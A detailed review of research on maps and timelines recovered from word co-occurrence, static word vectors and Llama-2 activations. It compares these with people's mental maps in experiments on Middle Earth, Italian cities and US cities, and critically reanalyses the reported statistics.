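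The two cases differ in how the other words are distributed. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August". "Near_to" appears with all the cities, and its counts indicate at most how central a city is. The number words in Karkada and colleagues' test did not help for a similar reason, since they appear about equally with all the months. The two results are therefore compatible. Standard methods fail to recover the map when the names co-occur uniformly and no other words vary with location, but natural text has many words that do. A large corpus still helps by making the counts for those words more reliable.

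Co-occurring names can also carry some geography by themselves, since Louwerse and Zwaan's web counts produced a map from pairs of city names alone.

### Removing sentences about capitals and cities

The closest test with real place names comes from research on analogies. *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings* (Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos, 2020) tests whether "Berlin" and "Germany" must appear together in word2vec's training text for it to complete "Paris is to France as Berlin is to …". The usual method takes the vector for "France", subtracts "Paris", adds "Berlin" and picks the nearest word.

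The researchers trained word2vec on four-fifths of a three-billion-word web corpus, then trained it again on versions with some sentences removed. For each relation, such as capital and country, one version left out every sentence that contained both words of a pair. A stricter version left out every sentence that contained any two words from the relation's list, so "Lisbon" never shared a sentence with "Portugal", "Spain" or "Madrid". The last two columns show how often the right answer was among the 50 nearest words.

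| Relation | Correct, full text | Correct, pairs removed | Correct, strict removal | In top 50, full text | In top 50, strict removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World capital and country | 49.4% | 31.3% | 30.1% | 91.2% | 78.6% |
| US city and state | 14.1% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 62.1% | 49.9% |
| Country and nationality adjective | 86.4% | 80.2% | 81.3% | 97.9% | 97.7% |
| Average of six relations | 51.9% | 43.7% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 77.7% |

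Removing sentences also makes the names rarer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Chiang and colleagues checked this by adding, for each removed sentence, two new ones that each contained one of the two words. Accuracy was much the same, at 32.7 percent for capitals and 7.7 percent for US cities.

Capitals and US cities lost 37 and 45 percent of their accuracy, compared with 16 percent for the average relation, so sentences that name both places do contribute. But the errors suggest that the approximate location survives. Given Australia, Canberra and Spain, the vectors trained without the paired sentences ranked Madrid fifth, with Barcelona and Valencia in the first two places. These vectors no longer identified the capital but still grouped Spanish cities with Spain, so an answer that the analogy test marks wrong can still be close on a world map.

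Korchinski and colleagues made a similar change directly to the PMI table in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They set the entries for analogy pairs in Wikipedia data to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. The deletion added noisy eigenvectors that affected only long vectors, which fits Karkada and colleagues' finding that the months still form a circle in vectors of moderate length.

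### Words that track temperature and longitude

To find which words other than city names might carry much of the signal, Barenholtz measured how similar each word's vector was to each city's vector, then correlated each word's similarities with a property of the cities.

Of the words that track temperature, "dengue" and "tropical" are associated with hot places, and "skiing" and "chemist" with cold ones. "Conservatory" also tracks temperature, probably because many well-known music conservatories are in Europe. "Chemist" and "conservatory" are unrelated to weather, so a probe that predicts temperature may partly be picking up European institutions or British English. In the October 2026 revision, which uses Gurnee and Tegmark's places, British spellings track longitude, probably because many of the western places are in the United States, where writers use American spelling.

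Searching a whole vocabulary can turn up strong correlations by chance. Among 400,000 unrelated words, the best would correlate at about 0.45 with any property of 100 cities. With the 33,500 places in the revision, that figure falls to about 0.03, or somewhat higher because places in the same country are not independent. Barenholtz presents the revised list as descriptive and does not claim statistical significance.

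Even a genuine correlation shows only that a word could help a probe. Barenholtz removed information from the vectors to find out what the probe depends on.

### Removing directions from the vectors

The procedure starts with a category of words, such as country names. Barenholtz collected the vectors of these words and found the directions in which they differ most, up to 20 of the 300 dimensions. These directions span the category's subspace. If the columns of $U$ are the directions, each at right angles to the others and of length 1, then

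$$x' = x - U U^{\top} x$$

is the vector $x$ of a city without its component in that subspace. He applied this to every city, trained a new probe and recorded how far R² fell. The names of the cities and the corpus stay the same, and only the finished vectors change.

In the first version, which used 100 cities, GloVe predicted latitude with an R² of 0.71. Removing the country-name subspace lowered this by 0.41, removing the climate subspace by 0.07, and removing the compass-direction subspace by 0.01. The small effect of removing compass directions supports Louwerse and colleagues' view that explicit statements about which city lies north of another contribute little.

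Removing any subspace might lower the score simply because the vectors have fewer dimensions left. Barenholtz therefore also removed 100 random subspaces of the same size and checked how far the real drop lay outside the range of the random drops. Removing 105 random dimensions, more than a third of the total, lowered the R² for latitude by only 0.05. Removing the subspaces of all six categories, which together also have 105 dimensions, lowered it by 0.44, so latitude depends much more on these directions than on random ones.

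But random directions are too weak a baseline. A random set of 20 directions holds on average 20/300, or 7 percent, of the variance of the vectors. Real words tend to lie in directions where the vectors vary a lot, and in the revision the country-name subspace held 17 percent of the variance of the place vectors, so removing it takes away more information of every kind. The revision therefore compared each category with 200 sets of random words, matched to the category in number, frequency, capitalization and vector length, and removed the same number of dimensions for each set.

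The next table shows the drops in R² in the revision. Before removal, R² was 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The average drop for the matched random words is in parentheses.

| Category | Drop for latitude | Drop for longitude |
|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
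| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Compass directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

Removing the country-name subspace still has the largest effect, but the effect is far smaller than in the first version. The probe keeps four-fifths of its latitude score, compared with about two-fifths before. The number of training places probably accounts for much of this difference. A probe trained on 80 cities can learn only from the most obvious directions, while one trained on more than 25,000 places can still find latitude in the many weaker directions that remain. The first version's scores also came from only 20 test cities, so its 0.41 is imprecise.

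Barenholtz first concluded that country names, climate vocabulary and regional terms carry most of the geographic signal. In the revised version, he concludes that the signal is not confined to the subspaces associated with these words. The revision is stronger evidence because it covers more places and uses a stricter control.

### Why the drops don't add up

The subspaces for the different categories overlap, so their separate drops are not shares of the signal. "Brazil" and "tropical" have similar vectors in some respects, so removing the country names also removes part of the climate information, and the separate drops count that part twice. In the first version, the drops for country names, climate and compass directions add up to 0.41 + 0.07 + 0.01 = 0.49, which is more than the 0.44 drop from removing all six categories at once.

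Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose two entries of a vector each contain a full copy of the latitude. Removing either one leaves R² unchanged, because the new probe uses the other, but removing both reduces R² to zero. A small drop in R² after removing climate words can therefore mean either that they contain little information about latitude or that other words contain the same information.

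Which words carry the signal depends on the property being predicted. In the first version, removing the climate subspace lowered the R² for temperature from 0.47 to −0.17 but hardly affected the R² for latitude. Removing economic and cultural terms had no detectable effect on latitude but a clear effect on temperature. Barenholtz attributes the effect on temperature to the association in text between climate and economic development.

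The direction that separates "France" from "Nigeria" also separates French from Nigerian surnames, currencies and institutions, so removing it from a city's vector removes all of these distinctions. The large effect of removing the country-name subspace therefore shows that the probe relies on differences between countries, but not necessarily on their names. Testing the names themselves would require deleting them from the corpus and training new vectors, as Chiang and colleagues did with pairs of names.

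The same limitation applies to longitude. In the first version, only the country-name subspace had much effect on it, and Barenholtz suggested that longitude might come from city names that appear together. None of his removals tests this, because a city's co-occurrence with other cities affects the same 300 numbers as its co-occurrence with everything else. The remaining longitude signal could come from neighboring cities, British spellings or thousands of other words outside the six categories.

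## Text-derived maps compared with people's mental maps

People could in principle learn some of their geography from the same regularities in text, which is why much of the early work on text-derived maps came from cognitive scientists. Many in that field assume that people instead build mental maps mainly from what they see and where they go, using a dedicated spatial system in the brain. The best-known parts of this system are place cells and grid cells, neurons in and around the hippocampus that fire when an animal is at particular locations.

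### The symbol interdependency hypothesis

The psychologist Max Louwerse developed this idea into what he calls the symbol interdependency hypothesis. Tillman, Hutchinson and Louwerse (2013), in *Geographical Estimates are Explained by Perceptual Simulation and Language Statistics*, divide it into three claims: language encodes perceptual relations, such as which things are close together or which is above the other; people use both these language patterns and perceptual simulation (re-creating in the mind what something looks or feels like); and how much each contributes depends on the task and the material. According to Louwerse and Connell (2011), people rely more on language patterns when they process words superficially and more on simulation when they process them deeply. Someone who reads about Hayward and Oakland together could therefore get a rough sense that they are neighbors,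 and picture a map only if asked exactly where Hayward is.

Louwerse at first gave language a very large role, arguing in *Symbol interdependency in symbolic and embodied cognition* (2011) that word statistics can explain results that other researchers had attributed to simulation. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and his colleagues accept much of the same evidence but hold that only simulations represent meaning, and that word statistics merely help people perform some laboratory tasks.

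Recchia and Louwerse point out that the hypothesis requires both that it be possible to infer locations by combining word statistics with places one already knows, and that people actually do so. They established the first by averaging the positions of a city's strongest co-occurrence partners, and left the second to other studies.

### Readers and map learners in Middle Earth

Almost everyone has seen a map of their own country, so it is hard to tell what they learned about its geography from text. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, studied J. R. R. Tolkien's fictional Middle Earth. They estimated the locations of its cities from co-occurrences in *The Lord of the Rings* and *The Hobbit*, and these estimates predicted the cities' true longitudes and latitudes.

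They then compared people who had read the books with people who had memorized a map and never seen the text. Both groups marked the cities on paper, and their estimates were very similar. The map learners' estimates matched the true layout better, but the estimates computed from the text matched the readers' estimates better than the map learners'.

The hypothesis predicts this result, which is better evidence than the similarity Louwerse and Zwaan found between newspaper maps and students' drawings, because the two groups had learned from different sources. But readers also follow the plot. Tolkien's characters walk from Rivendell to Moria and on to Lothlórien, so the names of these places appear close together in the text. A reader who remembers the journey would also put the places close together, without having tracked which names co-occur. Readers may also have looked at the maps included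 in many editions of the books.

### A compass made from two words

Gatti and colleagues used the words for the cardinal points to supply the directions that MDS maps lack. They define the linguistic latitude of a city $k$ as

$$\cos(k, \text{North}) - \cos(k, \text{South})$$

and its linguistic longitude in the same way, using "East" and "West". If Oslo had a cosine of 0.35 with "North" and 0.25 with "South", its linguistic latitude would be 0.10, and positive values mean north. (The sentence in the article that explains the formula has the subtraction the wrong way round, which would make positive values mean south. The formula itself is correct.)

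This is a linear probe whose weights come from two words instead of from training. If $\hat{k}$, $\hat{n}$ and $\hat{s}$ are the vectors of the city, "North" and "South", each scaled to length 1, the formula equals $\hat{k} \cdot (\hat{n} - \hat{s})$. The weights are the entries of $\hat{n} - \hat{s}$, and finding them doesn't require any city's coordinates. The result has no units, so it can order cities from south to north but not give their latitudes in degrees.

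Gatti and colleagues tested the method on 25 European capitals, using fastText vectors in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, French, Dutch and Norwegian. True latitude explained 24 percent of the variance in linguistic latitude, and true longitude explained 10 percent of the variance in linguistic longitude. (These are pseudo R² values, a version of R² for models that also allow for differences between cities and between languages.)

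The method works better than these figures suggest when its results are averaged across languages. A city's true coordinates are the same in every language, so the tests of their effects depend on each city's average across languages. The reported t statistics, 5.92 for latitude and 4.20 for longitude with 23 degrees of freedom, correspond to R² values of about 0.60 and 0.43, respectively, for these averages. Much of the error therefore differs between languages and partly cancels out.

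So text contains some information about absolute direction, at least for a reader who knows what "north" means. Linguistic latitude depends entirely on the compass words. This is consistent with Barenholtz's finding that a trained probe hardly needs them, because the probe can find latitude in many other directions in the vector space.

The compass words have meanings besides direction. "East" and "West" referred to the two sides in the Cold War, and Prague belonged to the East although it lies farther west than Vienna. The longitudes estimated from text for European capitals may partly reflect this division.

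### Stations on the underground

In *A map of words*, Anceresi, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried the same method within cities. They used the names of 1,083 underground stations in Berlin, London, Madrid, Milan and Paris, with fastText vectors in the local language. They expected this to be harder because people write less about stations than about cities, and many station names have other meanings. For example, the vector for "Angel", a London station, mostly reflects the word's use for a heavenly being.

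Stations with less similar vectors were farther apart in four of the five cities. In Madrid, the relationship had the same direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Linguistic latitude and longitude also predicted the true coordinates across the five cities (p = 0.006 and p = 0.048). But by a rough calculation from the reported F statistics, each accounts for less than 1 percent of the variance, so the method could not place a station on a map with useful accuracy.

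Spelling also shapes fastText vectors, so it could explain some of even this small effect. Acton Town, East Acton, North Acton and West Acton are close together in west London, and they would have similar vectors because they share the letters of "Acton", even if nobody ever wrote about them. "North Acton" also contains the word "North". The results are therefore weak evidence that co-occurrence encodes the locations of stations.

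### Response times to pairs of US cities

Researchers have used response times to test whether people draw on word statistics when they think about places. Zwaan and Yaxley found that people responded faster when "attic" appeared above "basement" on a screen than when the order was reversed, and attributed this to mental images of a house. Louwerse later found that words for higher things also tend to come first in text, and that how often the words appeared in each order predicted response times better than the perceptual explanation did.

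Tillman and colleagues applied this design to the 50 largest US cities. They showed pairs of city names to 93 students in Memphis and asked whether the two cities were close together. One group saw the names stacked vertically, and the other saw them side by side. Some pairs were arranged as on a map, for example with Memphis above Miami, and others were reversed. The researchers then tried to predict response times from the true difference in latitude or longitude and from how often the two names appear together in Google's web collection.

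The true difference predicted response times in every condition. Co-occurrence predicted them only when the names were in reversed positions (p = 0.013 for vertical pairs and p = 0.044 for horizontal pairs). Tillman and colleagues conclude that people rely on word statistics when the layout on the screen makes the map harder to picture.

The evidence for this switch is thin. The study tested the two arrangements separately but did not test the difference between them. If the effect of co-occurrence had the same direction and precision in both, the difference for vertical pairs would be only about 1.3 standard errors, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The study also measured co-occurrence with the logarithm of raw counts instead of PMI, so people may have responded faster to frequent pairs simply because they recognized the names of famous cities.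 The effect of distance is also unclear, because the results section reports faster responses for cities that are farther apart and the discussion reports slower ones.

### Which city is farther north?

Gatti and colleagues showed 43 Italian students pairs of names from a list of 11 Italian cities and asked them to choose the more northern city as quickly as they could. In a second experiment, 41 students saw a red dot on a blank map of Italy and chose which of two cities was at the dot. This experiment used nine of the cities, and the map should have encouraged the students to rely less on language.

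For each pair, the researchers calculated the gap between the cities' true positions and the gap between their linguistic positions. They used only latitude in the first experiment and both coordinates in the second. The two kinds of gap were too strongly correlated to use in one statistical model, so the researchers fitted separate models and compared them by AIC, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity. The models were equally complex, so a difference of $d$ in AIC means the better model makes the data $e^{d/2}$ times as likely. The last column gives this ratio, based on the smallest difference reported.

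| Task and measure | Pseudo R², true gap | Pseudo R², linguistic gap | Better model by AIC | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More northern city, accuracy | 0.29 | 0.23 | True | 240 |
| More northern city, speed | 0.05 | 0.07 | Linguistic | 4,900 |
| City at the dot, accuracy | 0.03 | 0.02 | True | 20 |
| City at the dot, speed | 0.02 | 0.01 | Linguistic | 3 |

True position better predicted whether students answered correctly, while linguistic position better predicted how fast they gave correct answers. Gatti and colleagues conclude that people use both spatial and linguistic knowledge, and that text reproduces distortions in people's mental maps.

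The result for speed is convincing only in the first task, if at all. In the second, the linguistic model is just three times as likely, and it explains less of the variance. Even the first task's ratio of 4,900 is probably too high, because the statistical models allowed for differences between pairs and between students but not for cities shared between pairs. The 11 cities form 55 pairs, and each city appears in ten of them, so one unusually easy or difficult city affects all ten.

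The claim about distortions has a bigger problem, because the analysis used the size of each gap and ignored its direction. Suppose text incorrectly put Naples far north of Perugia. A student who relied on text would wrongly choose Naples as the more northern city, but the analysis would predict a quick, correct answer because the gap is large. The experiments therefore test whether pairs that are far apart in text are easier for people, not whether people make the same mistakes as a text-derived map.

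### Distance from Milan

Gatti, Anceresi and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing geographical judgments into spatial, temporal and linguistic components*, addressed a weakness of the earlier experiments by testing true and linguistic distance in the same model. They asked 58 students which of two Italian cities is closer to Milan. Linguistic distance was 1 minus the cosine between a city's vector and Milan's. Across 67 cities, it correlated with true distance at 0.46. They also included the shortest travel time by train, which had no detectable effect on the answers.

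The students were right 84 percent of the time. An increase of one standard deviation in the true gap nearly tripled the odds of a correct answer, while the same increase in the linguistic gap raised them by about 20 percent. Responses were about 6 percent faster with the same increase in the true gap and 2 percent faster with that in the linguistic gap. The linguistic gap therefore helped predict performance beyond true distance, but its effects were small and only just significant (p = 0.03 for both accuracy and speed). The stronger effect of true distance on speed differs from the 2022 results, though the question was different.

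The small effect of language may not reflect geography. Milan's vector has a cosine of 0.638 with Rome's and 0.633 with that of Bergamo, a much smaller city about 50 km from Milan. The researchers note that this is probably because Milan and Rome are both large cities that people write about in similar ways. Latina, one of the 12 cities in the experiment, is also the Italian word for "Latin", which affects its vector too. The analysis again ignored the direction of the gaps, so a pair still counted as easy when text put the wrong city closer to Milan.

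### Writers who already know the map

The people who wrote the texts knew where places are, and most had learned it partly from maps. Text and people's judgments can therefore agree because mental maps influence text, even if nobody learns geography from reading. For example, if Italians think of Palermo as very southern, they will write about it that way and answer quickly when an experimenter asks about it.

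Text-derived maps and people's mental maps could also both depend on the social associations of direction words. In Italy, "North" and "South" also name a richer and a poorer part of the country. A city that people regard as typical of the South will probably have a vector close to "South", and anyone who grew up in Italy will find the city easy to place, whether they learned about it from books, school or television.

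Errors shared by text-derived maps and people's mental maps would be better evidence than shared accuracy, because real geography cannot explain them. But shared errors could also have a common cause. The psychologists Alinda Friedman and Norman Brown argue that people who don't know where a city is infer its location from other things they know, such as its region. Writers make the same inferences. Gatti and colleagues reply in their 2024 study that word statistics may be one of the sources people draw on for such inferences. That is plausible, but their results would fit equally well if writers and students held the same beliefs for other reasons.

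The London Underground could help separate geography from what people have learned from maps, because its official map is a diagram that doesn't show stations in their exact positions. If text matched the diagram better than the stations' real positions, this would suggest that writers' knowledge of the diagram had shaped the text. Anceresi and colleagues found no difference, but the diagram's coordinates correlate at 0.95 with the real ones, so the two are too similar for this test to reveal much.

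Another objection is that the models learn from far more text than a person could read. By Anceresi and colleagues' figures, the fastText vectors come from about 640 billion words. A person who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads less than 800 million words in 70 years. Anceresi and colleagues respond that such a corpus represents the experience of a whole community of speakers, but each person has to learn from their own share of it. The Middle Earth study is a better response, because Tolkien's books contain well under a million words and still yielded a map. A small amount of text can be enough if it mentions the same places repeatedly.

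Middle Earth is also the only case here in which researchers compared people who had learned about the same places from different sources. A stricter experiment would give people different texts about the same invented towns. The texts would state the same facts but vary how often each pair of names appears together, much as Avery and colleagues did with their algorithms. If people then drew the frequently paired towns closer together, neither the plot nor prior knowledge of a map could explain it.

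## Static vectors and language models compared on the same places and people

A language model trained only on text can learn geography only from what people wrote, whereas the students in these experiments could also draw on maps and travel. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, argued that the geography in a model's activations goes beyond surface statistics, because linear probes recovered coordinates and dates from Llama-2 very accurately. That argument depends on how well the same probes do on static vectors. Researchers made a small comparison of this kind in 2021, and Barenholtz made a much larger one in 2026.

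### Coordinates and death years in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. The places come from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and include lakes, bridges and cathedrals as well as cities. Each place had at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years. The historical figures are the most famous people who died in each decade from about 1000 BC to AD 2000, up to 350 per decade.

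The researchers ran each name through Llama-2, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained a ridge probe on 80 percent of the names. The table gives R² on the remaining 20 percent and includes two of their other sets of places for comparison.

| Model | World places | Historical figures (year of death) | US places | New York City places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.881 | 0.785 | 0.799 | 0.219 |
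| Llama-2-13B | 0.896 | 0.804 | 0.825 | 0.237 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.911 | 0.835 | 0.864 | 0.359 |

Small neural networks scored at most 0.02 higher than linear probes on world places, so a linear probe misses little. The New York set probably scores low because it consists largely of schools, churches and housing projects that people seldom write about.

A high R² does not by itself show that a network has learned anything. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed points on a plane through untrained networks with random weights. With about 100 features, a linear probe recovered the points almost perfectly. But these networks received the positions as input, in scrambled form. A place name doesn't contain its coordinates, so random weights could not supply them. Llama-2's R² of 0.9 must therefore reflect something it learned from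 text, though what it learned is still an open question.

In the first version of their paper, Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The later version uses the milder phrase "basic ingredients of a world model". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted the first version in *muddles about models*. He replied that deriving maps from text was not new, and doubted that language models did any better than the older techniques.

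Gurnee and Tegmark wrote that the older work covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. This is a fair description of the newspaper maps, but Gupta and colleagues, whom they also cite, used well over a thousand cities and got a strong correlation.

### Small language models and larger ones

Liétard and colleagues had already tested language models on the same cities as word2vec. They put each city's name into short sentences such as "He lives in X", averaged the activations over the last four layers and trained probes to predict its coordinates. The table gives the mean errors.

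| Model | Linear probe (km) | Small neural network (km) |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

Only BERT-large beat word2vec, and only with the linear probe. Liétard and colleagues concluded that language models encode little more geography than word2vec does. But they also report that Google's word2vec vectors were trained on 150 billion words of news, and BERT on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Word2vec had 45 times as much training text, so the comparison shows little about the two kinds of model.

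Gurnee and Tegmark instead blame the models' small size. The largest had 345 million parameters, which they call 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, though the ratio is about 200. Size does matter within the study, since the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa beat the small ones.

In *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) probed several families of models, from tiny ones up to Llama-2, on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places. Even the tiny models gave recognizable maps, and R² rose steadily with size in nearly every family. BERT-large did as well as Pythia-1B, a model three times its size, so in BERT-large Liétard and colleagues had tested one of the better small models.

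Larger models also have longer activations, which give a probe more numbers to predict from. Godey and colleagues tried to rule this out as an explanation by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which slightly lowered the scores. But a linear probe can make no predictions from two copies that it couldn't make from one, so this check could hardly have raised the scores. Barenholtz ran a better check by compressing the activations of Llama-2-7B to 300 numbers, the length of a typical word vector. R² fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 for latitude and from 0.88 to 0.87 for longitude.

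Errors fell on every continent as models grew, but Godey and colleagues found that they became more unequal between countries in relative terms, so the places that were already easy gained most. In the Pythia models, errors were somewhat smaller for places in countries whose names occur often in the training text, while the population of the place itself made no difference. These results fit the co-occurrence account, but they would also fit any other account in which models learn geography from text. The same is true of the improvement with size, because a larger model can retain more about obscure places in whatever form it stores them.

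### The same names as static vectors

Barenholtz's October 2026 revision uses the same places and people as Gurnee and Tegmark, the same training and test split, and the same kind of probe. He first repeated their experiment with Llama-2-7B and got 0.87 for places and 0.78 for people, almost exactly the published values. He then replaced the model's activations with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name.

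GloVe scored an R² of 0.50 for both places and people, word2vec scored 0.56 and 0.42, and fastText scored 0.59 and 0.57. Llama-2-7B scored much higher than all of them, so Marcus's doubt was mistaken, at least for these vectors. But in most cases the static vectors scored more than half as high as Llama-2-7B.

Averaging the vectors of the words in a name is a crude way to represent it. The average of "salt", "lake" and "city" contains little information about Utah. For people, averaging may work partly because names happen to go in and out of fashion. A reader who has never heard of Blanche of Castile, one of the figures in the set, could still guess that she was medieval.

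Llama-2 also starts with a fixed vector for each token, before its first layer. Averaging these vectors over a place's name predicts latitude with an R² of 0.53 and longitude with an R² of 0.60, about the same as the static vectors. By layer 24 of 32, both have risen to 0.88. The improvement must come from what the layers compute from the whole name, partly by identifying which place it refers to.

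Static entity vectors do not need this step because each belongs to one identified place or person. Barenholtz took them from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that learns vectors for words and Wikipedia articles together. The next table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have such a vector.

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
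|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| FastText, averaged words | 0.59 | 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For people, the entity vectors' R² is 0.07 higher than Pythia-2.8B's (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.15) and statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. For places, it equals Pythia's and is 0.11 lower than Llama-2's (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.24).

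The entity vectors match Pythia on places only in R². Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. The two measures can disagree because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can lower it a lot. Suppose one probe misses ten places by 2,000 km each, while another misses nine by 500 km and the tenth by 6,100 km. Their R² is almost the same, but the second is much more accurate for a typical place. Pythia's errors must be more like the second probe's. Some of Pythia's largest errors are probably on places that share a name with somewhere more famous, a confusion that entity vectors largely avoid.

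Llama-2 does better than the entity vectors on both measures. Its typical error is 758 km, while theirs is 2,448 km, about the distance from Paris to Moscow. When plotted, the entity vectors' predictions form a blurrier map than Llama-2's, but the continents are still in place.

### What the entity vectors start with

*Wikipedia2Vec* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2018) describes the program that produces these vectors. The program runs skip-gram on Wikipedia's text to get word vectors. It also trains each article's vector to predict the words around links to that article, and to predict which other articles are connected to it by a link in either direction.

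The last step adds information from links between articles to the co-occurrence of words. An article about a village usually links to the articles about its district and country, and Hecht and Moxley found that links are also far more common between nearby places. On a test of how closely entities are related, Yamada and colleagues got a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings with the link step and 0.61 without it. They also released English vectors trained without this step, so anyone could measure how much of the 0.79 depends on links.

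In the table, Wikipedia2Vec's word vectors score only 0.61 and 0.66 on coordinates, even though they come from the same text and training run as its entity vectors. The choice of corpus therefore can't explain why the entity vectors score higher. Identifying which place is meant, together with using the links, adds 0.13 to 0.18 to the score.

Wikipedia is also the source of the places, which could favor vectors trained on it. The program ignores tables and the fact boxes at the top of articles, where coordinates usually appear, so it doesn't simply copy the answers. But Gurnee and Tegmark chose places that many people look up on Wikipedia, and Barenholtz could compare only the 89 percent of places and 63 percent of figures that have an entity vector. The others are harder for every method. Llama-2's R² for latitude is 0.89 on places with an entity vector and 0.70 on those without, and GloVe's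 falls from 0.48 to 0.34. The scores in the table are therefore higher than they would be for the full set, but the drop is similar enough across methods that the comparison still seems fair.

The comparison favors Llama-2 in training data, since it learned from two trillion tokens, hundreds of times as much text as English Wikipedia contains. More text would probably help the static vectors, but perhaps not enough to match Llama-2. A far larger corpus improved GloVe only modestly in Konkol and colleagues' study, and the entity vectors would need to cut their median error by more than two-thirds.

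Barenholtz presents the entity vectors as an existence proof, not as a fair comparison with Llama-2. They show that fixed associations are enough for an R² of about 0.8 once the right place or person is known, but Llama-2 may reach its 0.9 in a different way.

### Sorting into countries and centuries

A probe can score well by placing every town at its country's center, so a good score may not require anything like a map. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility themselves. In that case, the geometry would come from the probe's training labels, and the model would encode only which country each town is in.

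Barenholtz used an oracle, a predictor that receives part of the true answer, to measure how well such a list would do. His oracle gets each place's country and predicts the average position of the training places there. It puts Seattle and Miami at the same point in the middle of the United States, yet its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's. An oracle that gets each person's century of death has an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

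Barenholtz tested whether the probes do more than sort items by country or century. He subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted positions and correlated what remained. Llama-2's correlation was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and GloVe's was about 0.05 for both. Within centuries, the highest correlation of any method in this comparison was 0.12. He concludes that the language models' advantage comes mostly from placing more items in the right country or century.

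Countries are small compared with the globe, and centuries are short compared with 2,800 years. Deaths spread evenly over a century have a standard deviation of 29 years, while that of the whole set is roughly 450 years, so century must account for about 99.6 percent of the variance. This would be true even of a perfect timeline. An error that is moderate on the scale of millennia is enough to scramble the order within a century.

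It is possible to work out how much scrambling to expect. Suppose a representation contains a true map or timeline, with random errors that have nothing to do with borders or centuries, and the probe shrinks its predictions toward the mean to allow for these errors. If a share $w$ of the variance lies within groups, the correlation within groups should be

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{w}{w + (1-R^2)/R^2}}$$

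Here $w$ is 0.04 for latitude, 0.03 for longitude and 0.004 for year of death. The table compares Barenholtz's results with this formula, using the R² he reports for each method on all the test items that GloVe covers.

| Correlation within groups | GloVe | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude within countries, observed | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Latitude, expected from a noisy map | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
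| Longitude within countries, observed | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Longitude, expected from a noisy map | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Year of death within centuries, observed | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Year of death, expected from a noisy timeline | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

For dates, the match is almost exact. At this level of accuracy, a real but noisy timeline is nearly impossible to tell apart from merely sorting people into centuries. Both would produce poor ordering within centuries, so the poor ordering is not evidence for either.

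For places, every method has a lower correlation than a noisy map would give, so the predictions partly follow national borders. GloVe falls furthest short, with about a third of the expected correlation. Llama-2 reaches almost three-quarters for latitude and a little over half for longitude. This suggests that country membership accounts for much of the predictions' accuracy, but that Llama-2 also captures some geography within countries.

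Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the item's true country or century. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and from 0.78 to 0.94 for year of death, even though this step discards the order of items within each country or century. But averaging many predictions cancels random errors whatever their source. By the same reasoning as before, R² for a noisy map or timeline would also rise, to about 0.95.

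A single probe for the whole world may also understate how much geographic information the activations contain, because ordering the towns within Belgium correctly hardly reduces its total error. Barenholtz found that Llama-2's activations ordered places within countries better after he removed the information about which country each place is in.

### Leaving out whole continents and periods

In these tests, the training set contained other places from the same countries. Barenholtz therefore also held out each of five continents in turn, trained a probe on the other four and tested it on the one left out. He did the same with five periods of history, each containing a fifth of the people. The table gives R² over all the held-out predictions. The last row is a rough estimate of R² for a probe that always guesses the average of its training items.

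| Vectors | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | −0.52 | −0.89 | −0.11 |
| Word2vec, averaged words | −0.40 | −0.94 | −0.16 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | −0.03 | −0.68 | −0.27 |
| Pythia-2.8B | −0.31 | −0.74 | 0.11 |
| Llama-2-7B | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.19 |
| Guessing the training average | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

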